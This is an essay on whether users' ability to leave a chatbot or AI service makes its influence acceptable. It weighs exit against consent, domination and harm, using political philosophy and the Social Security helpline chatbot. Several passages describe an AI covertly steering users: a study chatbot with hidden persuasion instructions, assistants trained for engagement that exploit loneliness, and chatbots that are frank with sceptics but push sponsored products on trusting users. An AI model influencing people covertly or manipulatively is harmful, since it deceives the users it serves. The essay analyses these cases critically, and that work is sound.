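# Whether a user's ability to exit should set the bar for acceptable AI influence

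## What it means to be able to leave

Chatbots, automated helplines and companion apps (chatbots built for a continuing personal relationship) influence what their users believe, want or do. Many people think this influence is easier to justify when users can leave. *Exit* means leaving a conversation, a service or a whole kind of service, so that its influence on you stops. The *exit standard* is the view that how acceptable an influence is depends on whether the people under it can leave. Its critics focus instead on whether people agreed to the influence, whether they have a say in how it works, or how much power somebody holds over them. The dispute is older than AI and draws mostly on political philosophy, law and economics.

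### Two users

Someone who spends an evening arguing with a chatbot about universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, may well be persuaded. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) had some American voters hold one openly persuasive conversation on the subject while others chatted about autumn. On a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, the persuasive conversation moved opinion 21 percentage points towards the side the chatbot argued, which is a large shift. But a user at home is free to change the subject, close the window or delete the app, and loses very little by doing so.

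Since April 2025, someone who calls Social Security's national phone line about a stopped payment has reached a chatbot. Social Security is the US programme that pays retirement and disability benefits to some 74 million people. *Social Security Praises Its New Chatbot* (KFF Health News) cites a survey in which more than a third of recipients said they could not afford necessities such as food or housing without their benefits. The agency's internal watchdog reports in *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (SSA Office of the Inspector General, 2025) that the chatbot covers 74 frequently asked questions. Automation as a whole handled about 300,000 calls a month in the 2024 fiscal year and almost 2.9 million a month in the next.

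John McGing, a former employee of the agency, called on his son's behalf to ask how to prevent overpayments that the government might later claw back, a question outside the 74. He told KFF Health News that the bot kept giving stock answers to other questions and that pressing keys did nothing, until it "glitched or whatever" and put him through to a person.

The chatbot on Social Security's phone line can influence callers even though nobody built it to change their politics. A caller who gets a wrong answer may believe it or give up, and so miss money they are owed. *How AI Is Changing Social Security Customer Service* describes about 25 test calls to the line by AARP, which represents older Americans. On some of them, the bot confused retirement benefits with Supplemental Security Income, a separate payment with different rules. AARP calls the test unscientific, and a lawyer it interviewed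 thought the bot had improved dramatically since its launch.

Callers can leave the chatbot by saying "agent". The head of the agency, Frank Bisignano, told the Associated Press in June 2026 that people may use the phone technology, talk to somebody or come to an office with or without an appointment (*After long waits at the Social Security Administration*, ABC News, 2026). Reaching an employee takes time, though less than it did. In September 2025, callers who stayed on hold waited 19 minutes on average, and those who chose a callback waited about an hour. Earlier in that fiscal year, the monthly averages had reached an hour and 40 minutes on hold and two and a half hours for a callback. A claimant who leaves the chatbot must still deal with the agency, because nobody else pays the benefit.

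### The argument, premise by premise

Most people will feel that the person arguing about basic income has less to complain of than the claimant. Spelled out, the reasoning behind that feeling goes roughly like this:

1. The user can leave, knows it, and would not have to bear an unreasonable cost by leaving.
2. Someone in that position who stays is staying voluntarily.
3. Someone who stays voluntarily accepts, at least to some degree, the influence that comes with staying.
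4. An influence that people accept is easier to justify than the same influence without their acceptance.
5. So the influence is more acceptable than it would be if the user could not leave.

An *exit cost* is everything a person loses or suffers by leaving: money and data, but also contacts, habits and attachment. In the barest sense, almost anyone can leave almost anything. The claimant is free to hang up and go without a pension. The first premise has to exclude that sort of freedom, so it needs a judgement about which exit costs it is fair to ask people to bear. For example, Dolores Taylor, an 84-year-old in a remote Alaskan town, needed to give Social Security her new bank details, but she could not reach a person by phone and was locked out of her online account. AARP reports that her remaining option was the Anchorage field office, a flight or a six-hour ferry trip away. A senator's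 office eventually sorted it out. Her difficulty was with reaching any human being, not with the chatbot in particular, but it illustrates what "you can always go to an office" may mean.

The first premise also requires that people know what they would be leaving. Velez and colleagues ran a covert version of their experiment alongside the open one. For eight weeks they gave some participants a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against the user's own view of basic income whenever the topic could come up naturally. These participants used the chatbot about as much as everyone else did. By the end they were slightly more likely to think it was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to go on using it. That is some evidence that people start to edge away from covert influence once they sense it, but until they sense it, the open door does them no good. (Even this was a mild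 case, since participants knew they were in a study and might meet persuasive material.)

The results also pose a problem for anyone who expects the exit standard to track danger. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion about a tenth as far as one open conversation. Yet under the exit standard, the open conversation is more acceptable, because the user can see it and stop it. A defender might reply that a person can be wronged without being harmed much. That seems right, but it means the standard has to be combined with a separate account of harm.

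The third premise is probably the weakest. Someone who keeps a chatbot because it fixes their spreadsheets has not thereby decided to accept its political nudges. *Consent* is informed and voluntary agreement to be influenced in a certain way. Staying gives at most *tacit consent*, which is agreement that others infer from a person's conduct. Lazar (2024) makes a related inference in *Governing the Algorithmic City* about resisting those who govern us through algorithms, arguing that having the option to resist and not taking it "indicates at least a minimal level of endorsement". If staying signals only minimal endorsement, it can provide only a small part of the justification for influencing users, and a company that wants to change their beliefs drastically will need further justification.

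### Persuasion, manipulation, coercion, domination

Whether being able to leave helps a user depends partly on how the influence works. *Influence* is any change one party causes in another's beliefs, attitudes or behaviour. *Persuasion* here means influencing people by giving them reasons to weigh. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that gets a user to exercise by explaining how exercise affects the heart. *Manipulation* works by deceiving people, exploiting a weakness or bypassing their judgement. In another example from the paper, a fitness assistant trained to maximise engagement withholds the risks of over-exercising and exploits the user's worries about their body.

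*Coercion* leaves a person with "no acceptable alternative", a phrase that Gabriel and colleagues take from the philosopher Allen Wood. The usual case is a threat of violence, but blackmail by text message also counts. To coerce someone is to close off every exit they could reasonably take, so a real ability to leave is a strong protection against coercion. It protects much less against manipulation, which can stop the user of the fitness app from wanting to delete it even though they could do so at any moment.

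*Domination* concerns power more than influence. It means being subject to power that another can use at will, whether or not they ever use it. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) applies the idea to social media and advertising algorithms, drawing on the political philosopher Philip Pettit. On Pettit's account, one person dominates another to the extent that they can interfere, with impunity and at will, in choices the other is in a position to make. The standard example is a slave whose kindly master never interferes. The slave is still not free, because the master could interfere tomorrow and the slave has to live with that in mind. Pettit writes that freedom requires open doors and also that "there be no doorkeeper who can close a door" more or less without penalty. A company that lets its users export their data today, but could withdraw the option next month, is such a doorkeeper.

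### Sufficient, necessary or graded

People who appeal to exit mean different things by it. Some think the ability to leave is *sufficient* to make influence acceptable, as in the everyday remark "If you don't like it, don't use it." Others think it is *necessary*, so that if people cannot leave, the influence is unacceptable whatever its other merits. Some hold a *graded* view, on which the standard gets stricter as leaving gets harder.

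I doubt that a user's ability to exit is enough to make AI influence acceptable, and an example that Gabriel and colleagues take from Keeling and Burr shows why.

An online casino could use software to spot likely gambling addicts and offer them a free bet each time their cursor drifts towards the exit. The gambler can easily close the page at any time, but the casino has aimed its influence at the decision to leave and picked out the people least able to make that decision well. Someone who defends the exit standard can answer that an addict is not really able to leave. That is reasonable, but it replaces a simple test (is there a way out?) with a hard question about each user's psychology.

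Exit is also not necessary for all acceptable influence. A benefits claimant cannot switch to another agency. If the agency's chatbot correctly tells them that a form is due on Friday, it influences them in a way they could not easily have avoided, and they are better off for it. A rule against all such influence would condemn most government communication with the public. But exit may be necessary for some kinds of influence, such as political advocacy, even if it is not for others, such as telling people the rules. Suppose the benefits line added a sentence praising the government to every answer. Many people would find that intolerable on a line they have to ring, but merely annoying in an app they could delete.

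The graded view covers both examples. It sets a minimum standard that applies even when people can leave freely, which deals with the casino, and it raises the requirements as leaving gets harder. A chatbot that people must get past to reach their pension would then need to be more accurate than one they consult out of curiosity, and to offer a quick route to a person. In Britain, people opt in to the government's chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, through an app, and helplines remain available to those who need them, according to the press release *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support* (2026). If that holds in practice, the same wrong answer about a pension would be bad in both countries but worse on the American line, where the chatbot answers first.

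The graded view is also the only one of the three that the numbered argument supports, because the argument concludes only that an influence is *more* acceptable, not that it is acceptable. But the view is hard to apply, since someone has to compare an hour on hold with a lost chat history or the distress of giving up a companion app, and these have no common unit.

### Leaving what?

The vocabulary of exit comes from the economist Albert Hirschman, whose 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* asked what people do when a firm, an organisation or a state they depend on gets worse. They can exit, as when a customer shops elsewhere or a citizen emigrates, or they can use *voice*, which means trying to change the thing from within by complaint, protest, vote or appeal. In Hirschman's account, customers hurt a firm by leaving it, but this does not always hold for online platforms. *Effective Voice*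 (2020) points out that when a user quits one community on a platform in disgust, the company may even gain, because it can add the departure to the profile it keeps for advertisers. Leaving in this way may still protect the user without putting any pressure on the company to behave better.

Hirschman's customer leaves one shop for another. With AI, a person might be able to leave at least four different things, and an argument that relies on one of them often gets its appeal from another.

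A conversation is the easiest interaction to leave. Someone arguing with an AI about basic income can end the argument by closing the window. A benefits claimant can hang up the phone just as easily, but their claim remains unresolved. The SSA Office of the Inspector General found that about 25 million calls to the Social Security line ended without service in the 2025 fiscal year, a total that includes callers who gave up in the queue, missed callbacks and busy lines.

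Leaving one provider for another is harder. Someone who has used the same assistant for two years has given it details about their job, their family and how they like things phrased, and a rival assistant starts with none of this information. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) cites Engels's argument that when people cannot take their data with them, the data they have already entered can lock them into a platform, and they lose bargaining power when prices or services change. But users can transfer some of this information. Velez and colleagues, who needed people to adopt an unfamiliar chatbot, asked those who already used AI to have their usual assistant write a "handoff document" with their preferences for the new one to read. Companies could make such transfers routine or difficult. The Social Security claimant has no second provider to switch to, so a handoff document would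 be useless.

A person may also want to give up chatbots altogether rather than switch to another one. A user of GOV.UK Chat can do this and ring a helpline instead. Leaving gets harder as more employers, schools and public offices make a chatbot the first point of contact, and Lazar raises the prospect of people coming to rely on language-model agents as "universal intermediaries" to digital technology. Someone who has never used a chatbot can still be affected by how chatbots influence other people's votes, and Velez and colleagues note that an effect as small as the one they found for covert persuasion could matter in a close election.

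Finally, an influence may already have changed a person's beliefs or habits. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people in Britain discussed policy questions with AI systems in text conversations that typically lasted about 14 minutes. Among participants who were later surveyed again, the AI had shifted agreement by 12.9 percentage points immediately after the conversation, and 1.9 points of that remained five to ten months later. Most of the effect had faded without anyone trying to reverse it. But the definition of exit given at the start requires the influence to stop, and a small part of it continued months after the participants had left the conversation.

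## The case for judging influence by whether people can leave

The philosophers who did most to defend exit as a moral standard were thinking about religious sects, communes and traditional villages. They asked what a liberal society should do about groups that treat their own members illiberally, and some answered that it should not interfere as long as members can leave. Few people would go that far about chatbots, but the same philosophers also examined when exit fails to protect people, and several of their conditions apply to AI almost unchanged.

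### Nozick and Kukathas on communities

The American libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick sets out the idea through a thought experiment in the last chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). You imagine the world you would most like to live in and fill it with people. Each of them can stay in your world or imagine one of their own and move there, and so can anyone they imagine. Nozick calls a world that everyone may leave an *association*, and a world that stops some people from leaving an *east-berlin*. He then asks which associations would last.

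In Nozick's model, where people can leave one world for another, an absolute monarchy would not be stable. If you made yourself king and exploited everybody, your subjects would all be better off in the same world without you, so they would move there. They would also leave behind any group of exploiters they could do without. Associations also compete for members. If one offers you less than your presence is worth to it, another gains by offering slightly more. Nozick concludes that people in a stable association get back what they contribute, unless they have all agreed to share things out in some other way. Nobody has to define or ban exploitation for this to happen, because people can leave.

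By the same reasoning, if an AI company's assistant quietly steered people towards its partners' products, its users would move to an otherwise identical assistant that didn't steer them. In the thought experiment, that second assistant is free to create, but in reality somebody has to build it.

Nozick calls the real-world counterpart the *framework*, a society of many communities that people can join if the members admit them and leave if they wish. A central authority stops communities from invading one another and enforces each person's right to leave. Almost anything is allowed inside a community. It may restrict which books circulate, regulate sex and interfere in people's lives for their own good, though Nozick would not let a state do any of these things. A small communist community may refuse to exempt a member from equal sharing, even if an exemption would be easy to arrange.

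Nozick then lists ways in which the real world falls short of the model. Finding out about other communities takes effort, and moving costs money. Some communities may keep their members ignorant of the alternatives. Telling people to leave once they have settled and made friends is also different from telling them not to join, particularly if the community has changed since they arrived. Nozick suggests that members could protect themselves with a contract term that compensates them if the community departs from what they agreed to, and they could spend that money on leaving. Users of an AI service are in a weaker position, since they normally accept the company's terms and cannot add their own.

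The most interesting of Nozick's restrictions for AI is that you may not design the people you create for your world in a way that you know will make them most want to stay. Without this restriction, you could create slaves whose greatest wish is to live there. They would never leave, and the argument would fail. The restriction covers only what you know, on the grounds that you can't exploit a desire you don't know about.

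That last step looks doubtful for AI. Suppose a company trains a chatbot to give whichever replies bring users back. The chatbot may learn to play on users' loneliness or vanity without anyone at the company noticing, and the company still earns money from those users. Anyone who takes Nozick's argument seriously therefore has to ask how users came to want to stay, as well as whether they are free to leave.

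The political theorist Chandran Kukathas relies even more on exit. In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), he pictures a free society as a group of islands, "competing and overlapping jurisdictions" with no single authority over them. Norton (2021), reviewing the book in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, explains that an association's members set its rules and can enforce them on one another, and that those who won't comply leave or face exclusion. On this view, freedom of association is valuable even to people with no interest in freedom, because it lets them live by their conscience, whether or not they chose the beliefs behind it.

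Fagan's critical study *Challenging the Right of Exit 'Remedy'* (2006) quotes Kukathas as calling the right to leave "the individual's only fundamental right". In Kukathas's view, any other rights derive from it or come from the community. The state may not interfere in an association's internal affairs or judge how good it is. Only individuals may judge it, by staying or leaving.

This position rests on an unusually modest view of choice. Will Kymlicka, another theorist of minority rights, bases the right to leave on personal autonomy, the ability to question and revise one's way of life. Kukathas replies that not every culture values autonomy, and that even in those that do, much of what people cherish comes from "whimsy rather than reflection". In his view, leaving is simply rejecting an authority, and people need no considered reason to do it.

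That suits the way people use AI. Hardly anyone deliberates about whether to keep an assistant on their phone, so nearly every app would fail a standard that required deliberation. But if being free to go is all that matters, it is hard to see how Kukathas could object to the online casino that offers free bets to addicts, since it holds nobody there by force.

### Nudges that people can avoid

Richard Thaler, an economist, and Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, apply the idea to much smaller influences. In *Nudge* (2008) they defend arranging choices so that people tend to choose what they themselves judge to be good for them. A nudge forbids no options, does not significantly change people's economic incentives, and must be "easy and cheap to avoid". Putting fruit at eye level in a canteen is a nudge, but banning junk food is not. An employer can nudge staff by enrolling them in a pension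 and letting them opt out with a simple form. Thaler and Sunstein call their view libertarian paternalism, and it is libertarian largely because people can easily avoid the nudges.

The nudge condition requires that people can avoid a particular influence without leaving the whole arrangement, while Nozick's requires only that they can leave. A diner who wants chips can reach past the fruit and go on eating at the canteen, but a member of Nozick's communist community who wants to keep their wages has to give up the community. If an AI assistant keeps urging its user to exercise, Nozick's condition requires only that the user can cancel the service. The nudge condition requires something like a switch that turns off the urging and leaves everything else alone. This protects users much better, particularly when the rest of the service is good, since few people will abandon a useful assistant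 over one irritating feature.

Still, a default works largely because people leave it alone. When nine employees in ten stay in a pension scheme, some have thought about it and some have never read the letter about it. Being able to opt out easily shows that they could have chosen otherwise, but it is much weaker evidence that they made a choice. Defenders of nudges fairly reply that some default is unavoidable, since a canteen has to put something at eye level and a chatbot has to mention something first. If people will be influenced either way, they are better off with an influence they can easily reject.

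### Taylor's key-keepers

Nozick and Kukathas defend exit on the libertarian ground that people have a right to associate as they please. Robert Taylor reaches a similar conclusion from republicanism, the political tradition concerned with domination. His *Exit Left* (2017) begins with an example from Philip Pettit, whose account of domination appeared earlier. Someone who drinks too much gives a friend the key to the alcohol cupboard and tells the friend to return it only at 24 hours' notice. That night the drinker begs for the key, and the friend refuses. The friend interferes with the drinker but does not dominate them, because the refusal follows the drinker's own stated wishes.

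In Pettit's version, the friend knows what to do because the drinker has explained it. Taylor asks whether explaining is necessary. If there were a market of key-keepers offering stricter or laxer service at different prices, the drinker could choose among them and leave any who proved unsatisfactory. The drinker would hardly have to explain anything, because their choice would show what they wanted. Key-keepers who misplaced keys or neglected the job would lose clients, so competition would keep them acting in the client's interests about as well as instructions would.

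Similarly, someone who wants to spend less time on social media could pick an AI assistant that blocks it after ten at night, and replace the assistant if it blocked the wrong things or let everything through.

The example has a weakness that Taylor's introduction does not discuss. If the drinker can change key-keepers on the spot at midnight, they will switch to one who hands over keys immediately, and the strict keeper will lose a client for doing what the client asked for when sober. The market works only if leaving takes a while, perhaps the same 24 hours. So when people take on an influence to control themselves, a short delay may serve them better than an instant exit, provided they chose the delay and it is the same length for everyone.

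Taylor thinks exit restrains arbitrary power only if it is "legally enabled, economically feasible, and costly to potential abusers". An abused wife, for example, needs a law that lets her divorce, enough money to live on afterwards, and a husband who would lose something if she left. When these conditions hold, the threat of leaving can also make complaints more effective, so that nobody has to leave.

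People tend to forget that the ability to leave protects users only if leaving also hurts the abuser. Social Security loses no revenue when callers hang up on its chatbot. If anything, its queue gets shorter. A company with a free chatbot might also be glad to lose users who take up a lot of computing time and never pay. If so, threatening to leave gives those users no leverage over how the company treats them.

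### Four arguments that are easy to run together

People who say that an influence is acceptable because users could leave may have any of four arguments in mind. Each argument depends on different assumptions, so an influence can be acceptable under one but not another.

Staying may be evidence of approval. If thousands of people could switch assistants in a minute and don't, they are probably getting something out of the one they have. This is a weaker claim than saying they have tacitly consented, because other evidence can outweigh it. But they are judging the whole service at once. Nozick observes that a person will "swallow the imperfections" of a package that is desirable on the whole. A user might keep a chatbot for its help with spreadsheets and put up with its political nudges. A setting to turn off the nudges would provide better evidence, although many people would leave them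 on because they didn't mind them, and they would look the same as the many who never found the setting.

The threat of users leaving may also discipline the provider. Taylor quotes Adam Smith's remark that a tradesman with a hundred or a thousand customers is not "absolutely dependent upon any one of them". Smith saw this as good for the tradesman, but it gives each customer less leverage. A company with a hundred million users can easily ignore any one of them, though it has to fear many leaving at once.

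It is also hard to tell from outside whether the possibility of users leaving makes a company behave well. Few users will leave if it does, or if the company has trapped them. A low departure rate is therefore weak evidence of good behavior unless one also knows how hard it is to leave.

In many markets, careful customers protect careless ones. A shop that cheats on weights will lose the few people who check, and since it uses the same scales for everybody, it has to be honest with those who don't. AI services can remove this protection, because a chatbot can respond differently to each user. If it is frank with people who check its answers and pushes sponsored products at people who never do, the sceptics have no reason to leave, so their scepticism doesn't protect the trusting users. The argument that users' ability to leave keeps a service honest is strongest when the service treats everyone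 alike, and personalisation weakens it even if leaving stays just as easy.

Another argument is that the ability to leave limits how much harm a provider can do, because users will leave if things get bad enough. This argument probably has the widest appeal, since it doesn't assume that users approve of anything or that providers respond to pressure. It depends heavily on how bad things must get before users leave, which the next part works out.

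Finally, exit lets people with different values choose different influences without a censor deciding for them. Nozick lists dozens of people, including Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Buddha and the baseball player Yogi Berra, and asks whether one kind of life would be best for all of them. Even if there were such a life, he argues, nobody could work out its details just by thinking. People would have to try different communities and leave the ones that didn't suit them, and good communities would gradually survive this filtering.

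People disagree about how an AI assistant should influence them. One user wants it to challenge their politics, another wants reminders to pray, and another wants it to say something when they order a third bottle of wine. A regulator who chose one way for all assistants to behave would have to overrule most of these users. If there are enough assistants to choose from, users can each pick one that suits them without a regulator overruling anyone. I would call this the best of the four arguments if it didn't have two limits.

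The argument doesn't support influences that nobody would knowingly choose, such as a hidden sales pitch. It also assumes that each person's choice mainly affects that person. Nozick notes that real communities, unlike imaginary ones, impinge on each other, and people whose votes a chatbot has changed affect others too.

### How much loss a user will tolerate

Simple arithmetic shows how far leaving limits harm. Suppose a service is worth *v* to a user when it behaves well, the best alternative is worth *u*, and leaving costs *c*. The service then starts to influence the user in a way that costs them *L*. If they stay, they have *v* − *L*. If they leave, they have *u* − *c*. They will stay as long as the first is at least as large as the second, so the largest loss they will tolerate is

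*L* = (*v* − *u*) + *c*.

With *v* = 50, *u* = 40 and *c* = 5, the cap is 15. If leaving is harder and *c* is 60, the cap rises to 70. Both caps apply only if the user notices the whole loss. If *c* is 5 and the user notices only a quarter of the loss, they will leave when the real loss reaches 60, because the part they notice is then 15.

| Best alternative (*u*) | Cost of leaving (*c*) | Share of the loss noticed | Largest loss tolerated |
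|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 | all | 15 |
| 40 | 60 | all | 70 |
| 0 | 5 | all | 55 |
| 40 | 5 | a quarter | 60 |
| 40 | 0 | a quarter | 40 |
| 40 | 5 | half | 30 |

*The service is worth 50 to the user in every row.*

The exit standard looks good in the first row. Whatever the provider does, a user who sees what is happening ends up with at least 35, which is what they would have after leaving. Regulators don't have to know what the provider is doing or agree with the user about what counts as a loss. The protection also covers kinds of influence that nobody has thought of yet. Making it one unit easier to leave reduces the harm a provider can do without losing the user by one unit, which is a good reason to hold providers to stricter rules when leaving is hard.

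A user may stay with a service worth 50 to them even when it causes them a loss of 70, if leaving would mean a loss of 60. They would be better off never having signed up, but they stay because leaving would be at least as bad, so their staying is not evidence of approval.

The third row shows that easy exit is not enough when users have no alternative worth having. The cap there is 55, even though leaving costs only 5. The cap is also high for a very good service, because *v* is large. Users of such a service still end up no worse off than if they had left, but the best assistants have the most room to influence people in ways they dislike.

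The bottom three rows pose the biggest problem for the standard. A user who notices a quarter of the loss and stays until it reaches 60 ends up with −10, when leaving would have given them 35. Removing every barrier to exit would lower the cap only from 60 to 40, while helping the user notice half the loss instead of a quarter would lower it to 30. With these numbers, telling people how a chatbot is trying to influence them protects them more than removing every barrier to exit. Real influence may be harder to notice than in this example, as the covert experiment by Velez and colleagues suggests.

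An influence can also change *u* and *c*. A companion app lowers *u* if it persuades its user that nobody else understands them, and raises *c* if it encourages them to depend on it. Either change raises the cap. Nozick's ban on designing people's wants is meant to exclude this danger, which a count of how many users leave would miss. The formula also assumes that the loss stops when the user leaves. If a chatbot gives a claimant the wrong deadline and they miss a payment, they do not get the payment back by leaving.

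### Okin's objection and the replies

The best-known objection to relying on exit comes from the liberal feminist political philosopher Susan Moller Okin. In *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002), she argues that in many traditional groups, the people with the most reason to leave are the least able to. Girls may get less schooling than boys, marry young to husbands their parents chose, and learn from early childhood that a woman's place is to serve. A woman brought up like this is legally free to leave, but she may have no money, no qualifications, and nobody outside the group to turn to.

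Okin adds that many such women want to stay and be treated decently among the people they love. A right of exit gives them a choice between putting up with poor treatment and losing everyone they know, so the burden of the remedy falls on the person who has done nothing wrong. *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability* (2022) repeats the concern that relying on exit can add to vulnerable members' financial and emotional distress.

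In Fagan's version, people who have a right of exit can use it only if they are able to think and act against the culture that formed them. Fagan argues that some women's upbringing leaves them without a real option of doing so, a problem that money would not solve.

Kukathas could reply that the right of exit means only that no authority may force a person to stay, not that leaving will be easy. To guarantee everyone the means to leave, the state would have to go into each community and decide which upbringings were acceptable, which the archipelago exists to prevent. Kukathas also recognizes how much leaving can hurt. *Exit, freedom, and gender* (Kukathas, 2012) has as its epigraph an 1899 letter by Raden Adjeng Kartini, a young Javanese woman who longed to escape the strict customs of her country. She writes that she could shake off the old traditions, but that her love for her parents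 is a stronger bond and holds her.

This reply is consistent, but it gives up most of what made exit attractive as a standard. If leaving would ruin people, their staying is poor evidence that they approve, their threats to leave aren't credible, and they can be badly harmed before leaving becomes the better option. The standard then only rules out keeping people by force. In *Living According to Conscience*, Baccarini and Perhat share Kukathas's wish to protect people's consciences, but conclude that a right not to be coerced isn't enough unless people also have the capability to leave.

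In *Republicanism and Markets*, Taylor argues for giving people the means to leave. A legal right to leave can further weaken the weaker party if they lack the means to use it. Taylor's example is no-fault divorce, which lets either spouse end a marriage without proving that the other did wrong. It gave many wives a way out, but it also let a husband threaten to leave a wife who had no income of her own. Taylor cites some evidence that the change was especially bad for stay-at-home mothers.

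Taylor thinks that the most vulnerable people often suffer when leaving first becomes easier, and benefit only when it becomes easier still. When private schools are the only alternative to a failing state school, the richer and more determined parents take their children out, and the families left behind lose the people who complained most effectively. Taylor would make sure the poorest families can afford to leave too, for example with vouchers worth more to them than to the rich. For women in abusive marriages, Taylor proposes shelters, restraining orders, a fair division of property, job training and perhaps a basic income. Taylor prefers these measures to closer supervision of families and firms, because officials with wide discretion can also dominate people.

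AI services could easily get stuck at a stage where only some users find it easy to leave. A user can simply ask one assistant to write a handoff document for the next, but many may not know that they can. If only confident users move, a company loses its most demanding customers and keeps those least likely to notice when the service gets worse. A transfer button that works for everyone would be better than an export file that only programmers can read.

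Resources for leaving deal well with Okin's point about money but less well with Fagan's about upbringing. For women in insular minorities, Taylor recommends civic education in childhood, so that they know their rights and what the wider society offers. Nozick likewise says that children must somehow learn about the alternatives, and admits that their home communities may object. Both replies are reasonable, but they rely on teaching that children cannot refuse. People seem to need some influence they cannot leave before they can make good use of the freedom to leave other influences.

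Taylor concedes that the approach hardly works for young children, since they lack the judgement to use exit responsibly. Nor does it work for elderly people who are no longer mentally competent, who have to depend on the conscience of their carers and, in extreme cases, on the state. Even mentally competent old people may need officials to supervise their care, or an enforceable say in it, if they have nowhere else to go. The same must be true of a young child or a person with dementia who talks to a chatbot, even if the conversation is easy to end.

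Crooked Timber's *Libertarianism without inequality (6)*, a 2004 post on a book by the philosopher Michael Otsuka, describes a disagreement about whether exit would be enough if everyone had the money, knowledge and confidence to leave. Many egalitarian liberals hold that a theocracy with an Inquisition and torture chambers would be illegitimate even if its people had a practical alternative to submitting. Otsuka presses them on why, since respect for people's choices might require others to accept the society as legitimate if its members really could leave or had voluntarily agreed to live under such laws.

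The torture chamber makes Otsuka's suggestion hard to accept, but it is horrifying partly because the victim could have left last year and cannot leave now. An adult who picks a harsh, bullying AI coach over many gentler ones can stop it mid-sentence. That makes it much easier to accept that the choice is theirs, as long as the coach has not also weakened their willingness to stop.

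## The case for consent as the standard

One reason to accept the bullying AI coach is that the user can stop it mid-sentence, and another is that the user asked for it. Philosophers who base legitimacy on consent think the request justifies the coaching, because they hold that an influence is legitimate when the person under it has agreed to it. To them, being able to leave matters only because staying can be a sign of agreement and leaving is a way to withdraw it.

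The philosopher A. John Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, defines consent as deliberately giving someone a right to act in matters where normally only you may act. If you tell an assistant to speak up whenever you order a third bottle of wine, you give its maker a new right to interrupt your evening.

Consent theorists object to some influence even when it leaves the user better off. The exit standard gives no reason to object in those cases, because the earlier arithmetic only capped the loss a user will tolerate. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, imagine someone with an excellent record as an investor whose friend spends impulsively. The investor would handle the friend's money better than the friend does, but still isn't entitled to handle it. An app that secretly got its users to exercise more would wrong them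 in the same way, at least slightly, even if they all ended up healthier.

People can also agree to an influence they can't immediately escape. Taylor's drinker, who handed over the key to the alcohol cupboard, can't get out of the arrangement tonight but agreed to that. Someone whose assistant covertly argues for basic income hasn't agreed to that influence, even though they can leave at any moment.

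### What staying proves

Hardly anyone expressly consents to their government, so theorists who base its authority on consent have usually had to infer it from something less explicit. John Locke argues in *Second Treatise of Government* (1690) that anyone who enjoys any part of a government's territory tacitly consents to obey its laws, whether they own land there, take a room for a week or just travel along the highway.

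For Locke, this agreement "begins and ends with the enjoyment", so people who sell their property and leave are free of it. He compares foreign residents to someone staying with another family, who has to follow the rules of the house but doesn't become a member of the family. But anyone who has expressly consented to join a commonwealth is bound to it permanently, unless the government dissolves or a public act cuts them off.

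App users seem rather like Locke's lodgers, and it seems fair to hold them to an app's rules while they use it. But a guest who accepts that dinner is at seven hasn't agreed to let the host try to change their will.

David Hume gives the classic reply to Locke in *Of the Original Contract* (1748). Hume argues that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages has no free choice to leave the country. Saying that the peasant consents by staying is like saying that a passenger freely accepts a captain's authority by remaining on a ship, even though the passenger was carried aboard asleep and would have to "leap into the ocean, and perish" to get off. Hume adds that we can infer consent only from people who think the matter is up to them. Most people believe they owe allegiance by birth, so they would deny having made any choice.

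Hume calls consent "the best and most sacred" foundation of government where it exists, but doubts that it often does. He thinks the truest case of tacit consent is a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its ruler and laws.

Someone who reads reviews of three assistants and installs one is close to Hume's foreigner. A benefits claimant who calls Social Security and gets a chatbot is closer to his passenger. Many users fall between the two. If an update adds a chatbot to a messaging app you have used for years, you didn't choose the chatbot, but you can still easily leave the app. Hume's passenger has two complaints, that he never chose to board and that he can't get off, and the exit standard addresses only the second.

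Simmons asks when silence counts as real consent. At the end of a board meeting, the chairman announces that the next one will be on Tuesday at eight instead of the usual Thursday, and asks for objections. Nobody speaks. The members have consented as fully as if they had shouted "aye". Simmons draws five conditions from cases like this, and the table applies them to an AI assistant.

| Simmons's condition | A user simply keeps using the assistant | The app announces that it will start recommending partners' products, and offers a week to opt out |
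|---|---|---|
| The person knows that their consent is in question | Usually not | Yes, if they see the notice |
| They have a reasonable period to object and know how | No | Yes |
| They know when it is too late to object | No | Yes |
| Objecting is reasonably easy | Only if leaving is | Yes |
| Objecting does not have extremely bad consequences | Depends on what they lose by leaving | Yes, they keep the assistant |

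A board that let members object only by doing a perfect back handspring would fail the fourth condition, and one whose chairman had objectors sacked and imprisoned would fail the fifth. A board would not fail either condition just because members were nervous of the chairman or afraid of losing a lift to the station. An easy exit would satisfy these two conditions, but the first three, which make silence count as an answer to a question, would still have to be met. Someone who has kept using an assistant for two years may never have been asked whether they consent to its influence.

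Simmons thinks people often mistake other things for consent. An act may show that someone *would* have agreed if asked, which is probably true of many users who put up with a few product recommendations. It may also bind them for some other reason. When you join a game of baseball, you have to accept the umpire's decisions, but arguably because you benefit from the game and not because you consented to anything. A company that offers a free chatbot funded by advertising could similarly argue that its users owe it some patience with the adverts. But that argument rests on fairness, so it justifies only what is fair and wouldn't cover adverts disguised as advice.

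Not everyone thinks Hume and Simmons settled the matter. Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, treats tacit consent as a reasonable presumption of actual consent, which the person can rebut. For AI, this would let a company assume that a long-standing user accepts its ordinary behaviour until the user says otherwise.

Puryear (2019) goes further in *Consent by Residence*, arguing that people can consent without intending to. A sign at the port terminal in Barbados says that entering counts as consent to a search. Puryear walked in to get to the town, without intending to agree to anything, and still consented. To consent, people need to act voluntarily and be in a position to know what their action means.

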